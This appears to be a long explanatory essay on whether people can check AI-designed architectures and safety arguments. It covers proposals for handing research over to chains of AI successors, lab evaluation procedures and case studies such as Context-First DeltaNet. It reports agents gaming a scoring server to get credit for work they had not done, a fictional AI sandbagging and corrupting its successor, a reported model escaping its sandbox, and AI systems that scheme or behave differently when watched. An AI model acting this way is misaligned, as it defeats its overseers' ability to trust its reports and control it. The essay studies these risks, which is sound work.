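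Reviewers may also be more suspicious than the argument suggests. One commenter on the paper expected people to find some bad work, realise there must be more, and discount all of it. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity, since people who know their evidence is poor won't become overconfident. Someone who replied accepted that knowing how much to trust AI-generated research is probably a core issue.

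This is a good objection. In the ten-paper example, it means that a sensible reviewer would have allowed for the 20% from the start. But the reviewer has to choose that number and has no way to check the choice. At 1%, the odds would be about 91 to 1 instead of 5 to 1, and a laboratory awaiting approval for an impressive new model would clearly prefer 1%.

Another commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems such as robots, thought part of the problem was easier than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers can define the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests have covered, and check whether the system behaved acceptably in each. This replaces one large judgement with many smaller measurements. The commenter conceded that the method doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence or prove that the list of situations is complete. It also doesn't address systems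 that behave differently because someone is measuring them.

Bowkis and colleagues don't think later work can be relied on to correct a safety assessment, so they conclude that agents must do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. People could improve their own judgement with help from other AI systems, or they could train agents on tasks whose answers can be checked and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could practise predicting the results of existing honesty tests to get better at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. People would have to judge the agent's new tests to find out whether this had happened, and that is the task they were trying to avoid.

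### Why tests still need an argument

A laboratory might try to avoid these problems by ignoring the AI's reasoning and accepting any architecture and training method that agents invent, as long as the result passes tests that people designed. According to an older argument, known as automation collapse, this saves less human thought than it appears to.

The argument compares three ways of dividing the work: people write the method for producing a safe system themselves, they let an AI write it and check only the experimental results, or they check the AI's reasoning as well. Checking only the results is a less attractive compromise than it looks, because a result is reassuring only if there is some reason to think that an unsafe system would have failed the test. There was no such reason in the case of the toy network's perfect score.

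People would have to explain why the whole process, including the agents' freedom to choose designs, is unlikely to produce an unsafe system that passes the tests before they could trust the tests as much as a good human-written method. That explanation amounts to a human-written safety method with some automated parts, and it needs the same scrutiny as any other. The tests may be trustworthy if the agents don't optimise too hard against them, but then people need to understand why the limit on optimisation is enough. If they can't supply the explanation themselves, they have to get it from the AI and check it, so they again face the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

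A human-written method with automated parts could still make research much faster, so the collapse isn't necessarily bad. But it means people need to write the safety argument before they start the automated process, especially if that process could also speed up work on riskier models.

One commenter argued more generally that people need an argument connecting what they have seen to safety, whether they study a process's specification before running it or run it and look at the output. That argument might be trivial for a simple process, but not for one with a lot of automation. Another commenter thought that testing alone could rarely set limits on behaviour across a very large range of inputs and actions, so people would have to design the behaviour or understand the mechanism behind it.

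People who check the AI's reasoning may also reject something sound. Suppose an agent tries thousands of rewordings of a harmless request until one makes a model misbehave. A commenter asked why this would be unrealistic evidence if the wording was natural, and the reply was that the failure is real but may not indicate bad intentions. The failure is enough evidence for a laboratory that rejects every model that can be tricked, but a laboratory that would accept a well-meaning model with this weakness could be misled into rejecting it.

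The argument ends with a suggestion that laboratories look for ways to automate less. If people can explain why a process that gives an AI a lot of freedom is safe, they may be able to build a more restricted one that is easier to analyse. For example, they could train one model to rewrite situations until another behaves badly, instead of using an agent that designs its own experiments. For architectures, this might mean letting agents search only within a family of designs that people already understand, which would rule out most new paradigms. The reply to a question about this suggestion was that restricting the process may not always be possible, and that the idea is hard to test while nobody has a well-developed argument that people can recognise correct safety work when an AI produces it.

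## The case for accepting a successor that nobody understands

The two views so far differ on how well people can check an AI's work, but both assume that people have to check it. A third view is that people could eventually stop checking. A laboratory could accept a successor whose design nobody understands if it had done well in tests and months of use, and if an earlier AI system that people had good reason to trust had examined and approved it.

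### Designs that people use without an explanation

Machine learning has long worked partly this way. Shazeer attributed the success of one layer to "divine benevolence", and developers adopted the layer because it scored well, without waiting for a better explanation.

Batch normalisation, another popular technique, came with an explanation that was probably wrong. While a network trains, each layer's weights keep changing, so the numbers it passes to the next layer keep changing too. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, then at Google, suggested that this drift, which they called internal covariate shift, slowed training down. To reduce it, they rescaled each value a layer computes to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across a small batch of examples, then had the network apply a learned scale and offset. An image classifier with batch normalisation matched the original's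 accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps.

In 2018 Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry, at MIT, tested the explanation by reintroducing the drift. They added random noise after the batch normalisation steps and kept changing its average and spread, until the layers' inputs were less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and better than one without it. They argued that batch normalisation instead helps by making the error change more smoothly as the weights change, which makes the network easier to optimise.

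Batch normalisation was standard in image networks by then, and it kept working as well as before. A reviewer in 2015 who insisted on a correct explanation would have had to reject it. People who want to accept a successor on its results can fairly say that the field has accepted a method that way before.

### When an AI could take over the checking

A good score was enough for people to accept batch normalisation, but a safety decision needs more evidence. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Joshua Clymer (2025) tries to work out what else it needs. He says a developer has passed the buck once AI agents do most of the company's software research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. This can happen without anyone deciding to do it. Suppose agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, as much as 5,000 people working eight-hour days. A researcher still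 has to approve each deployment, but wouldn't know if the agents were inventing their safety results.

Clymer judges the safety of handing over control relative to keeping people in charge. People leak secrets, make mistakes and stop responding to alarms that go off too often. He thinks replacing them with AI agents would improve safety if the agents met two conditions. First, they would have to be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires. A developer could check this over several months of use and hostile testing, and could also train a model on data that leaves out a year of AI safety research to see whether it rediscovers the results. Second, the agents would have to be about as safe as they appear, which he expects to be harder to establish.

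His main argument for trusting them is that an AI that behaves safely on tasks much like the real job will probably behave safely on the job itself, unless it is faking. He also offers weaker arguments. Developers could set agents to watch one another, so that several would have to misbehave at about the same time to do any damage, or reward them for reporting misconduct. People could also supervise an AI while it researched whether to hand over, then sample its records to see whether it had considered their objections. If it always had, they might conclude that more human work was unlikely to change the answer.

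Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar position more reluctantly in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* Deferring here means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make strategic decisions. People would keep control of long-run questions such as how to govern the world. Greenblatt thinks this may be the best option for a developer with little time, but he also thinks a rushed handover carries huge risks and more time would be much better.

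He would hand over to an AI only slightly above the minimum ability the job requires, which he puts at roughly the level of the best human experts. A more capable system is harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. Its extra speed wouldn't help much, because if people need several months to prepare a safe handover, it hardly matters whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do.

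### The chain of trust

Neither proposal requires people to judge a superintelligent system themselves. As in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, each system works on its successor and then hands over to it. People test system N, which is about as capable as they are, and decide it is at least as trustworthy as their own researchers. N designs N+1 and vouches for it, and N+1 does the same for N+2. People then trust N+2 because N+1 vouched for it, N+1 because N vouched for it, and N because they tested it. They may not understand any of the designs after the first.

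Clymer illustrates this with a simulated researcher that can do three months of good work. It vouches for a version that can do six months' work, which vouches for one that can do a year's, and so on. Ten doublings would extend three months of work to 256 years. Each version only has to judge a successor twice as capable as itself, which seems much easier than judging the last one directly.

But a chain of ten handovers can fail at any one of them. A handover is sound if the successor is as trustworthy as the system that vouched for it. If each handover independently has a 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.98^10, or about 82%. For the whole chain to be 98% reliable, each handover would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

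Real handovers are unlikely to be independent, and the answer depends heavily on how they are related.

| Assumption about the ten handovers | Chance that all are sound |
|---|---|
| 2% risk each, independent | 82% |
| 2% risk each, all from one shared flaw | 98% |
| Risk starts at 2% and halves each time | 96% |
| Risk starts at 2% and grows by two points each time | 31% |

A shared flaw can make the chain more reliable than independent flaws would. If the only possible problem is a fault in a test that every system uses, the handovers all succeed or all fail together, so the whole chain is as reliable as a single handover, but no later check would reveal the fault. The risk could also fall along the chain if each system judged better than the one before. It would rise if small faults in judgement carried over to the next system, or if each successor were harder for its predecessor to assess.

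Greenblatt hopes that risk will fall with each successor. He describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which an AI is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so. Clymer compares the idea to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a gentle push but leaves the bowl after a hard one, though he says he doesn't know whether AI systems would behave like this. Greenblatt is fairly confident that some such basin exists, but thinks it might be very hard to reach. He tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% if the first system is good enough, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers.

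Nobody has measured any of this, so the 90% is a judgement. Greenblatt is also unsure how much work it would take to stay in the basin. Keeping each generation trustworthy might take almost no effort, or ten times as much research effort as making it more capable. If it took ten times as much, a company racing a competitor would be under strong pressure to move to the next system before finishing the checks.

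### If the first system is not trustworthy

Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming and with anything else that would make behavioural tests badly misleading. Clymer's main argument has a similar condition. If that condition isn't met, the chain could do harm. If N had aims of its own, designing N+1 would give it a good opportunity to pass them on, and N would also write the report on whether N+1 was safe. N+1 could then do the same for N+2. Adding more systems to the chain wouldn't help, because each would be assessing a successor that shared its aims.

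*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a failure of this kind. It is fiction written as a forecast, so it shows how such a failure could happen but isn't evidence that one will. In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain uses its AI system Agent-4 to design Agent-5. Agent-4 doesn't share the goals the company tried to give it, and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. The company finds warning signs. For example, Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add noise to its workings, as if it had been holding back. In one ending, the company continues and Agent-5 serves Agent-4. In the other, the company takes Agent-4 offline and returns to older models.

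Even an AI with no hidden aims might be a poor judge. In a comment on Clymer's post, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He imagined a funding organisation that holds essay contests to find out what it is getting wrong about AI risk, but always gives the prize to someone reassuring. An AI trained on those decisions would learn to be reassuring too.

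Clymer replied that developers should train an AI to imitate how sensible people change their minds when they get new evidence, rather than to repeat the developers' current opinions. If the AI does this well and isn't faking, letting it think for a long time should turn out about as well as letting people think that long. This is a better target, but people would still have to decide which changes of mind were sensible, and Yudkowsky's judges would presumably be bad at that too.

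Another commenter asked what a developer should do after catching an AI that plans to behave well now and defect later. Training against the warning sign might remove the plan or teach the AI to hide it, and the developer couldn't easily tell which. Clymer suggested training against one detection tool and using another to check whether the training had worked. He agreed that such research is tricky and that researchers must stay suspicious throughout, and he regards preventing this deception as the main problem to solve before people hand over to AI.

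A change of paradigm would weaken the chain even if every system in it were honest. Suppose N had correctly judged several generations of language models and then proposed a brain-like AGI that kept learning while in use. Its record would show only that it was good at judging language models. Clymer's main argument depends on test tasks that resemble the real job, and here both the system and the work of judging it would be new. N might still be a better judge than any person, which is all that Clymer's comparison requires. But if neither N nor people could judge the new system well, the developer could decide not to build it.

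The precedents have a similar limit. The history of batch normalisation is a good reason to accept an unexplained architecture for its performance, but it gives little reason to accept an unexplained safety case for a system that could do irreversible harm. If an experiment with batch normalisation failed, researchers lost some computing time and could remove the layer. Researchers in many laboratories also tried it on many networks, so its record didn't depend on one company's tests.

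### Small steps, varied reviewers and an older system

One reply from supporters of handing over is to keep each increase in capability small, so that N can still understand most of N+1. But smaller steps require more handovers. If a developer splits ten handovers into twenty and the risk of each falls from 2% to 1%, the chance that all are sound stays at about 82%. Smaller steps help only if halving their size cuts the risk of each handover by more than half. That is plausible if most of the risk comes from sudden jumps, but a new paradigm may not divide into small steps.

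Developers could also use several different AI systems as reviewers, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Clymer worries that one persuasive idea could spread through every copy and change its values. Systems with different training might notice the change in one another. He suggests training them on different data and limiting how they communicate, which would also make it harder for them to cooperate against their developers. A commenter objected that combining safe parts doesn't generally produce a safe whole. This is a fair warning about the whole arrangement, but it doesn't show that varied reviewers would do worse than identical ones.

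The developer could also keep the older system to monitor its successor and, if necessary, replace it. One commenter on Clymer's post proposed that the developer stop training any model that showed deceptive reasoning, quarantine it and have earlier models study it. This would work best soon after a handover, while the older system could still recognise a problem and the newer one had little control over the company's computers. The company would also have to be willing to go back to the older system. The two endings of *AI 2027* branch from that decision.

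### What laboratories check before they use a new model

Under their published safety procedures, laboratories test models and restrict what they can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a review of its behaviour and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

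During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because, it says, it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, the company tests whether it tries to get round security restrictions and replays records of real coding work to see how it behaves. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat while it reasons is easier to catch. The model goes through more tests before public release, and outsiders run some of them for the most capable models.

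These tests all examine behaviour, while isolation and monitoring limit the damage if the tests miss something. The procedure 日本時事新聞 describes doesn't require anyone to explain why the architecture works. The monitoring test still examines what the model does, but it comes closest to checking the design, because a model that did all its reasoning in internal numbers would leave no written reasoning to monitor.

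OpenAI's thresholds for stronger safeguards also depend on what a model can do. Its *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains that Astra needed stronger safeguards because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A model that couldn't do this wouldn't cross that threshold, however unfamiliar its architecture.

OpenAI also wants more documentation of training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published later that month, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment, so they address how a company runs its training, which tests of a finished model can't fully show. OpenAI describes complete safety cases as a goal and says they are hard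 to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

Outside evaluators could look more closely at the training recipe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 that embedded evaluators would help assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to employees'. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, such as some details of computing power and training, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess the company's safeguards and monitoring and its models' alignment. OpenAI's summary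 of their task doesn't mention architecture.

An outsider with this kind of access can disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR reached both judgements after seeing a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data.

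*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These objections matter more for a successor that nobody understands than for an ordinary model. If the public couldn't assess the design and the company wanted to release it, the evaluators might be the only people able to examine its training and object, but Anthropic hasn't given them the power to stop a release.

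## How readable AI-invented designs have been so far

Most of the architectures that AI systems have invented so far combine parts that specialists already know, and a patient reader can work out exactly what each one computes. So nobody has had to choose between rejecting a design and accepting one that no one understands. It is less clear how much knowing what a design computes helps a reviewer.

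A team of AI agents found the Context-First DeltaNet architecture in October 2026. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, asked sixteen copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, an existing language model architecture. Each copy started with about 2,000 words on a different field, such as estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements or deciding what a computer should keep in fast memory. In each of 80 iterations, one agent proposed a change, explained why it should help and stated what result would count against it. Two AI reviewers checked the proposal, one for its mathematics and the computing it would need, and the other for its novelty and value. A separate agent wrote the code. No step required a person's approval. The team tested 63 candidates with about 150 million parameters,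 and Liu and colleagues retrained the best one with 1.3 billion.

### A memory of fixed size

Context-First DeltaNet is a linear attention architecture, a type that processes long texts with less computation than a standard Transformer. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard Transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token. The key describes what the token's information is about, the value holds that information, and the query describes what information is needed at that point. The model compares the current token's query with every earlier key and returns a mixture of the values, weighted towards the best matches. It must store all the earlier keys and values, and a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons.

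Linear attention replaces this growing archive with a matrix *M*, a table of numbers whose size never changes. To store a value *v* under a key *k*, the model multiplies every entry of *v* by every entry of *k* and adds the results to the matrix:

*M* ← *M* + *v k*ᵀ

To look something up, it multiplies the matrix by the query, giving *Mq*. If the query equals *k*, *k* has length 1, and the matrix holds nothing else, the result is exactly *v*.

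When a fact changes, plain addition mixes the old value with the new one. Suppose one sentence in a text schedules a meeting for Monday and a later sentence moves it to Thursday. Let the key for the meeting's day be (1, 0), the value for Monday (4, 0) and the value for Thursday (0, 4). After both sentences, a query about the day returns (4, 4), an equal mixture of Monday and Thursday.

The delta rule, from which DeltaNet takes its name, avoids this by looking up the old answer before writing. The model subtracts what the matrix currently returns for the key from the new value, and stores only the difference:

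*M* ← *M* + (*v* − *Mk*) *k*ᵀ

In the example, the matrix returns (4, 0) for the meeting's day, so the difference is (0, 4) − (4, 0) = (−4, 4). Adding this difference removes Monday and stores Thursday.

| After reading | Answer with plain addition | Answer with the delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| "The meeting is on Monday" | (4, 0), Monday | (4, 0), Monday |
| "It has moved to Thursday" | (4, 4), a mixture | (0, 4), Thursday |

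A matrix with two-entry keys can still store only two facts that don't interfere with each other. If the model had stored the meeting's room under the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with (1, 0), moving the meeting to Thursday would also shift the answer about the room by 0.6 × (−4, 4), or (−2.4, 2.4). Liu and colleagues trained models with 128-entry keys, but a long text can easily contain more than 128 facts. Much of the research on linear attention is therefore about what to forget and how to correct the rest. Gated DeltaNet added learned forgetting to the delta rule, and Gated DeltaNet-2 controls erasing and writing separately.

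### What the agents changed

The agents kept the matrix and added a second memory, a single list of numbers that Liu and colleagues call the context vector. The matrix's output depends on the query, while the vector contributes the same amount for every query. This is a bit like going from *y* = *ax*, which only describes lines through the origin, to *y* = *ax* + *b*, with the matrix as *a* and the vector as *b*.

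For each token, the model updates the two memories in order:

1. The memories jointly predict the token's value, and the model subtracts this prediction from the actual value to get an error.
2. The model uses part of the error to correct the vector.
3. It recalculates the error with the corrected vector.
4. It uses the remaining error to correct the matrix, much as in the delta rule.

A reader can work out more than this from the published formulas. Their built-in limits imply that correcting the vector removes at most about 16% of the error before the matrix update, and less than 1% at the start of training. The vector doesn't fade by itself, though, so small corrections can add up over a long text.

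The record of the search also shows where the design came from. An agent with a background in linear attention introduced the vector, building on earlier published work. Another agent added a learned reference point, and a third, from adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections to suit the reference point. The next version corrected the matrix first, which improved text prediction but made reasoning and retrieval worse, so an agent working from ideas about predictive representations reversed the order.

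At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category. Both models had the same computing budget.

| Test at 1.3 billion parameters | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on WikiText (perplexity, lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Prediction error on LAMBADA (perplexity, lower is better) | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 52.65% | 54.53% |
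| Finding facts planted in long texts | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Retrieving facts from real documents | 32.52% | 33.41% |

These gains are modest, and Liu and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so it is hard to say how much is luck. The results behind the average for planted facts also differ widely. Across 14 combinations of task and text length, the new design did better on six, worse on six and the same on two.

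The scores the agents saw during the search showed a much larger improvement than the full test did. At 150 million parameters, retrieval rose from 28.9% to 50.0% in the search, but only from 25.8% to 29.8% on the full test. On one task with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the new design scored 98% during the search and 1% on the full test. As a shortcut, the search evaluator revealed the first token of the answer and kept supplying the correct text as the model went along, whereas the full test made the model write the answer itself. The larger model scored 99.6% on the same task in the full test, so the design is capable of the task. But a reviewer who had read only the architecture would have had no reason to distrust the 98%, because the problem was in the evaluation.

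### What a reader of the formulas knows

Readers can say what Context-First DeltaNet computes, so they clearly understand it in the first of the three senses. As with human-made architectures, they can't predict from its formulas how a chatbot built on it would behave.

It is harder to say whether people can explain why the winning design works. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that correcting the vector first gives priority to information useful for every query and leaves the matrix to handle the rest. This is plausible, and the version that corrected the matrix first did worse on reasoning and retrieval. But before testing, the agents also gave plausible reasons for designs that then failed. Of the 41 tested designs that modified an earlier candidate, only 9 scored higher than the candidate they modified. Chance and poor implementation may account for some of the other 32, and human researchers'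 ideas often fail as well. Still, a good explanation before the experiment was a weak guide to the result, and the explanation for the winning design is one that happened to accompany a high score.

The AI reviewers can't settle this, because they judged proposals before training, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards don't guarantee the work is correct or new. They also point out that counting parameters and completing a training run don't prove the code matches its specification. A person could check this by rebuilding the design from the four steps and the formulas, which seems manageable for one architecture of this size.

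### A hundred variations on familiar parts

An earlier system produced many more designs than anyone would want to rebuild. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, in which language models propose linear-attention architectures, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. It ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the system's filters. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and reported 105 as state of the art.

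Researchers trained five AI-invented designs at 1.3 billion parameters. Averaged over 14 tests, the best scored 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet, while Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points higher than DeltaNet. One of the five scored below Mamba2.

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, presented this as an "AlphaGo moment", a reference to the program that beat the world's best Go players. Online readers were less impressed. One described the winning designs as piles of gates and routes produced by brute-force refinement. The strongest design, for example, runs local and long-range paths side by side, each with its own gate, where other designs make the paths compete. Following all the connections takes some effort, but the individual parts are ordinary. Another reader suspected that the winners had just had lucky runs.

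Luck alone probably doesn't explain the results. If the 150 designs had been no better than DeltaNet, about half at most should have beaten it, but 105 did, which would be surprising unless DeltaNet's own score was unluckily low. The ranking of the finalists is less certain. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it, mostly because of one test. If a better design can score that far below a worse one, a lead of 0.97 points is only weak evidence that a design is better.

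The models in the comparison also trained on the same amount of text, but not for the same computing time. The five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory at peak, compared with about 11 for DeltaNet. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports on the same 1,773 runs, acknowledges that the designs may not be as fast as the best human-engineered ones even when fully optimised.

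Research by humans has much the same problem. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer and found that most made no meaningful difference.

The most useful finding for readability is that Xu and colleagues' search was free to produce strange architectures but did best with fairly normal ones. A language model traced each component to the human literature, the system's own experiments or original thinking, and classed 10.1% of ideas as original across all the designs but only 6.6% in the top 105. The best designs relied heavily on gates and convolutions, which are standard parts, and seldom used exotic ones such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. However, the classification depends on the model's judgement. Another language model also supplied a third of each design's score, partly for elegance, which may have favoured conventional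 designs or well-written proposals.

The system also condensed the 105 designs into general rules and applied them to three other architectures. The best variants gained 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points, with the largest gain on the architecture most like DeltaNet. A rule that works on a new architecture is closer to an explanation than a high score is, but the smaller gains are hard to interpret because they come from the best of several variants.

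Another project made its designs easy to read by limiting the parts its agents could use. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRA-Compose, which gave 11 agents 24 hours to search for good combinations of basic computational blocks. The project tested tiny models and scaled up the most promising, producing 14 architectures, some built from Transformer parts and others mixing in blocks from Mamba. At about a billion parameters, the best Transformer design improved accuracy by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, and the best mixed design improved it by 3.8%. Anyone who knows the blocks can read such a design, but reading it doesn't explain why one arrangement beats another.

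The same team gave 20 other agents more freedom, asking them to write new attention mechanisms from scratch. On two long-text tasks, their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and baselines differ, but they are little evidence that agents already need unfamiliar mechanisms to do well.

### An idea that looked alien

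Training methods may be a better place than architectures to look for strange ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak supervisors, the best method developed by nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of the performance gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues worried that the agents might improve their scores by piling up tricks, so they tracked complexity using a rating by Claude, the number of lines of code, and the number of lines in a plain outline of the method. Complexity rose with the score at first, then stayed nearly level as the score kept rising.

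This eases the worry that the designs will sprawl. The agents usually tested what happened when they removed a component, which kept useless parts from accumulating. But line count is a poor measure of how hard an idea is to understand, since Shazeer's unexplained layer fits in a few lines and a long program can be easy to follow.

Wen and colleagues called most of the methods intuitive and simple, but described one, Overlap Density, as alien. It scored 0.75. The method tries to pick out the examples that the weak model has probably labelled in a useful way, and trains the strong model only on those. It starts from the strong model's embeddings, lists of numbers that place examples the model treats as similar near one another. It then scores each example on four questions:

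- Can a simple classifier predict the weak model's label from the example's position?
- Do neighbouring examples have the same label?
- Does the example lie in a crowded region?
- Was the weak model moderately unsure, neither certain nor guessing?

The method adds up the scores, keeps the top half of the examples and balances the two labels.

The recipe is odd but readable. Each question has a rationale. For instance, very confident labels may come from shortcuts, and very uncertain ones may be noise. "Alien" seems to mean that a person would have been unlikely to think of the combination. Wen and colleagues write that all the agents' ideas remain understandable, and that checking them takes far less time than inventing them would have. This directly supports the view that people can check ideas they couldn't have invented, though the researchers built the experiment themselves and were unusually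 well placed to check it.

Understanding the methods didn't tell Wen and colleagues which would work elsewhere. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems and gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78.

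The method estimates when the weak model is likely to be wrong, then combines the weak model's labels with the strong model's own preferences between two answers. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues could diagnose the failure because they knew what the method relied on, though this understanding helped them more after the experiment than before it. They suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely, so a better attempt might succeed.

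The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Agents also used the scoring server to find correct answers. They submitted their predictions twice with a single answer changed, and learned from the higher score which answer was right. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

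None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. The tricks are easy to understand once someone describes them, so the obstacle was thinking to look for them rather than readability. Later studies of automated research test how often reviewers do look for them.

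Anthropic warns that future ideas could become much harder to verify, or contain corruptions that people struggle to catch, and calls this "alien science". Wen and colleagues expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward agents only for results. They suggest legibility training, which would presumably reward agents for work that people can follow. The reward would have to favour explanations that are true, not just ones that reviewers find clear. Otherwise, it would run into the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe with training for approval.

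### Why a discovery may come without an explanation

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, traces the problem to the difference between design and search. A designer builds something from understood parts and divides it into pieces that people can describe simply. For example, a programmer might write a long calculation, then turn part of it into a function described as "finds the lowest point of a curve". Others can use the function without knowing how it works, and can look inside if they doubt the description. Search doesn't include this step, because it needs only a way to score candidates and keeps whichever one scores highest.

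Flint's example is sorting whole numbers. Someone could write a sorting program, or train a neural network on examples until it sorts correctly. The network might pass millions of tests, but there would always be longer lists and larger numbers left untested. To trust it in every case, Flint would want to work out what each piece of the network did. A programmer who designed the sorting method would already know what each piece of the program did.

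One reader objected that Flint was demanding perfection, and that people rightly trust many systems that sometimes fail. The objection seems right for most uses of a new architecture, but not where a single failure could do irreversible harm.

Automated research systems combine design and search. The agents that found Context-First DeltaNet wrote down reasons, used familiar parts and learned from failed versions, as designers do. The version with the best benchmark scores then won, as in search. Another reader of Flint's argument suggested asking whether something works because of the explanation given for it or because of the evaluation that selected it. Here, 9 of 41 attempts were improvements, which suggests that much of the success came from the evaluation.

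Good documentation may not be enough either. A third reader pointed out that a modern engineer can understand a new smartphone because it resembles earlier ones and comes with specifications, while Isaac Newton would have learned almost nothing from a pile of smartphones. Flint replied that Newton could presumably have learned if he had been given all of a modern engineer's background knowledge. But if AI invents a new paradigm, people might not have the background yet, and someone would have to write it. Context-First DeltaNet is readable in an afternoon because of years of published work on linear attention.

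### When the discovery is a formula, and when it is a network

People have sometimes explained a discovery after the search. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google, used an evolutionary search over short programs to find Lion, an optimiser. They removed steps that made little difference, which left a program only a few lines long. For each weight, Lion tracks the direction in which recent examples have been pushing it, then moves the weight by a fixed amount in that direction, however strong the push. It also shrinks each weight slightly, in proportion to its size.

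Lion worked well on many tasks, but it wasn't obvious what problem its rule solved. Later that year, Lizhang Chen and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin showed that Lion reduces the error while keeping every weight within a fixed range. Suppose each update moves a weight by a fixed step of 1 unit and also shrinks it by a tenth. A weight of 12 shrinks by 1.2, but the step can push it outward by only 1, so it returns towards 10. Below 10, the step is larger than the shrinkage and can move the weight either way. Lion therefore keeps weights between −10 and 10. Theorists could work this out because the search had produced a formula to study.

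DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, searches for the rule an agent uses to learn from rewards, and the rule it produced is much harder to read. People normally write such rules, for example one that raises the agent's estimate of a move that turned out better than expected. In DiscoRL, the rule is a second neural network. It takes in the agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent to adjust towards. Training changes this network's weights so that the agents learning from it get more reward.

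The resulting rule outperformed leading human-written ones on a standard set of Atari games and also worked in games that were not used to discover it. A programmer can read the second network's code and see how many layers it has, but the learning rule is in the weights, so Oh and colleagues had to study it by experiment, as they would any trained system. They found, for example, that it had taught agents to make predictions that changed shortly before important events such as rewards. This helps explain what the rule does, but much less fully than a formula would.

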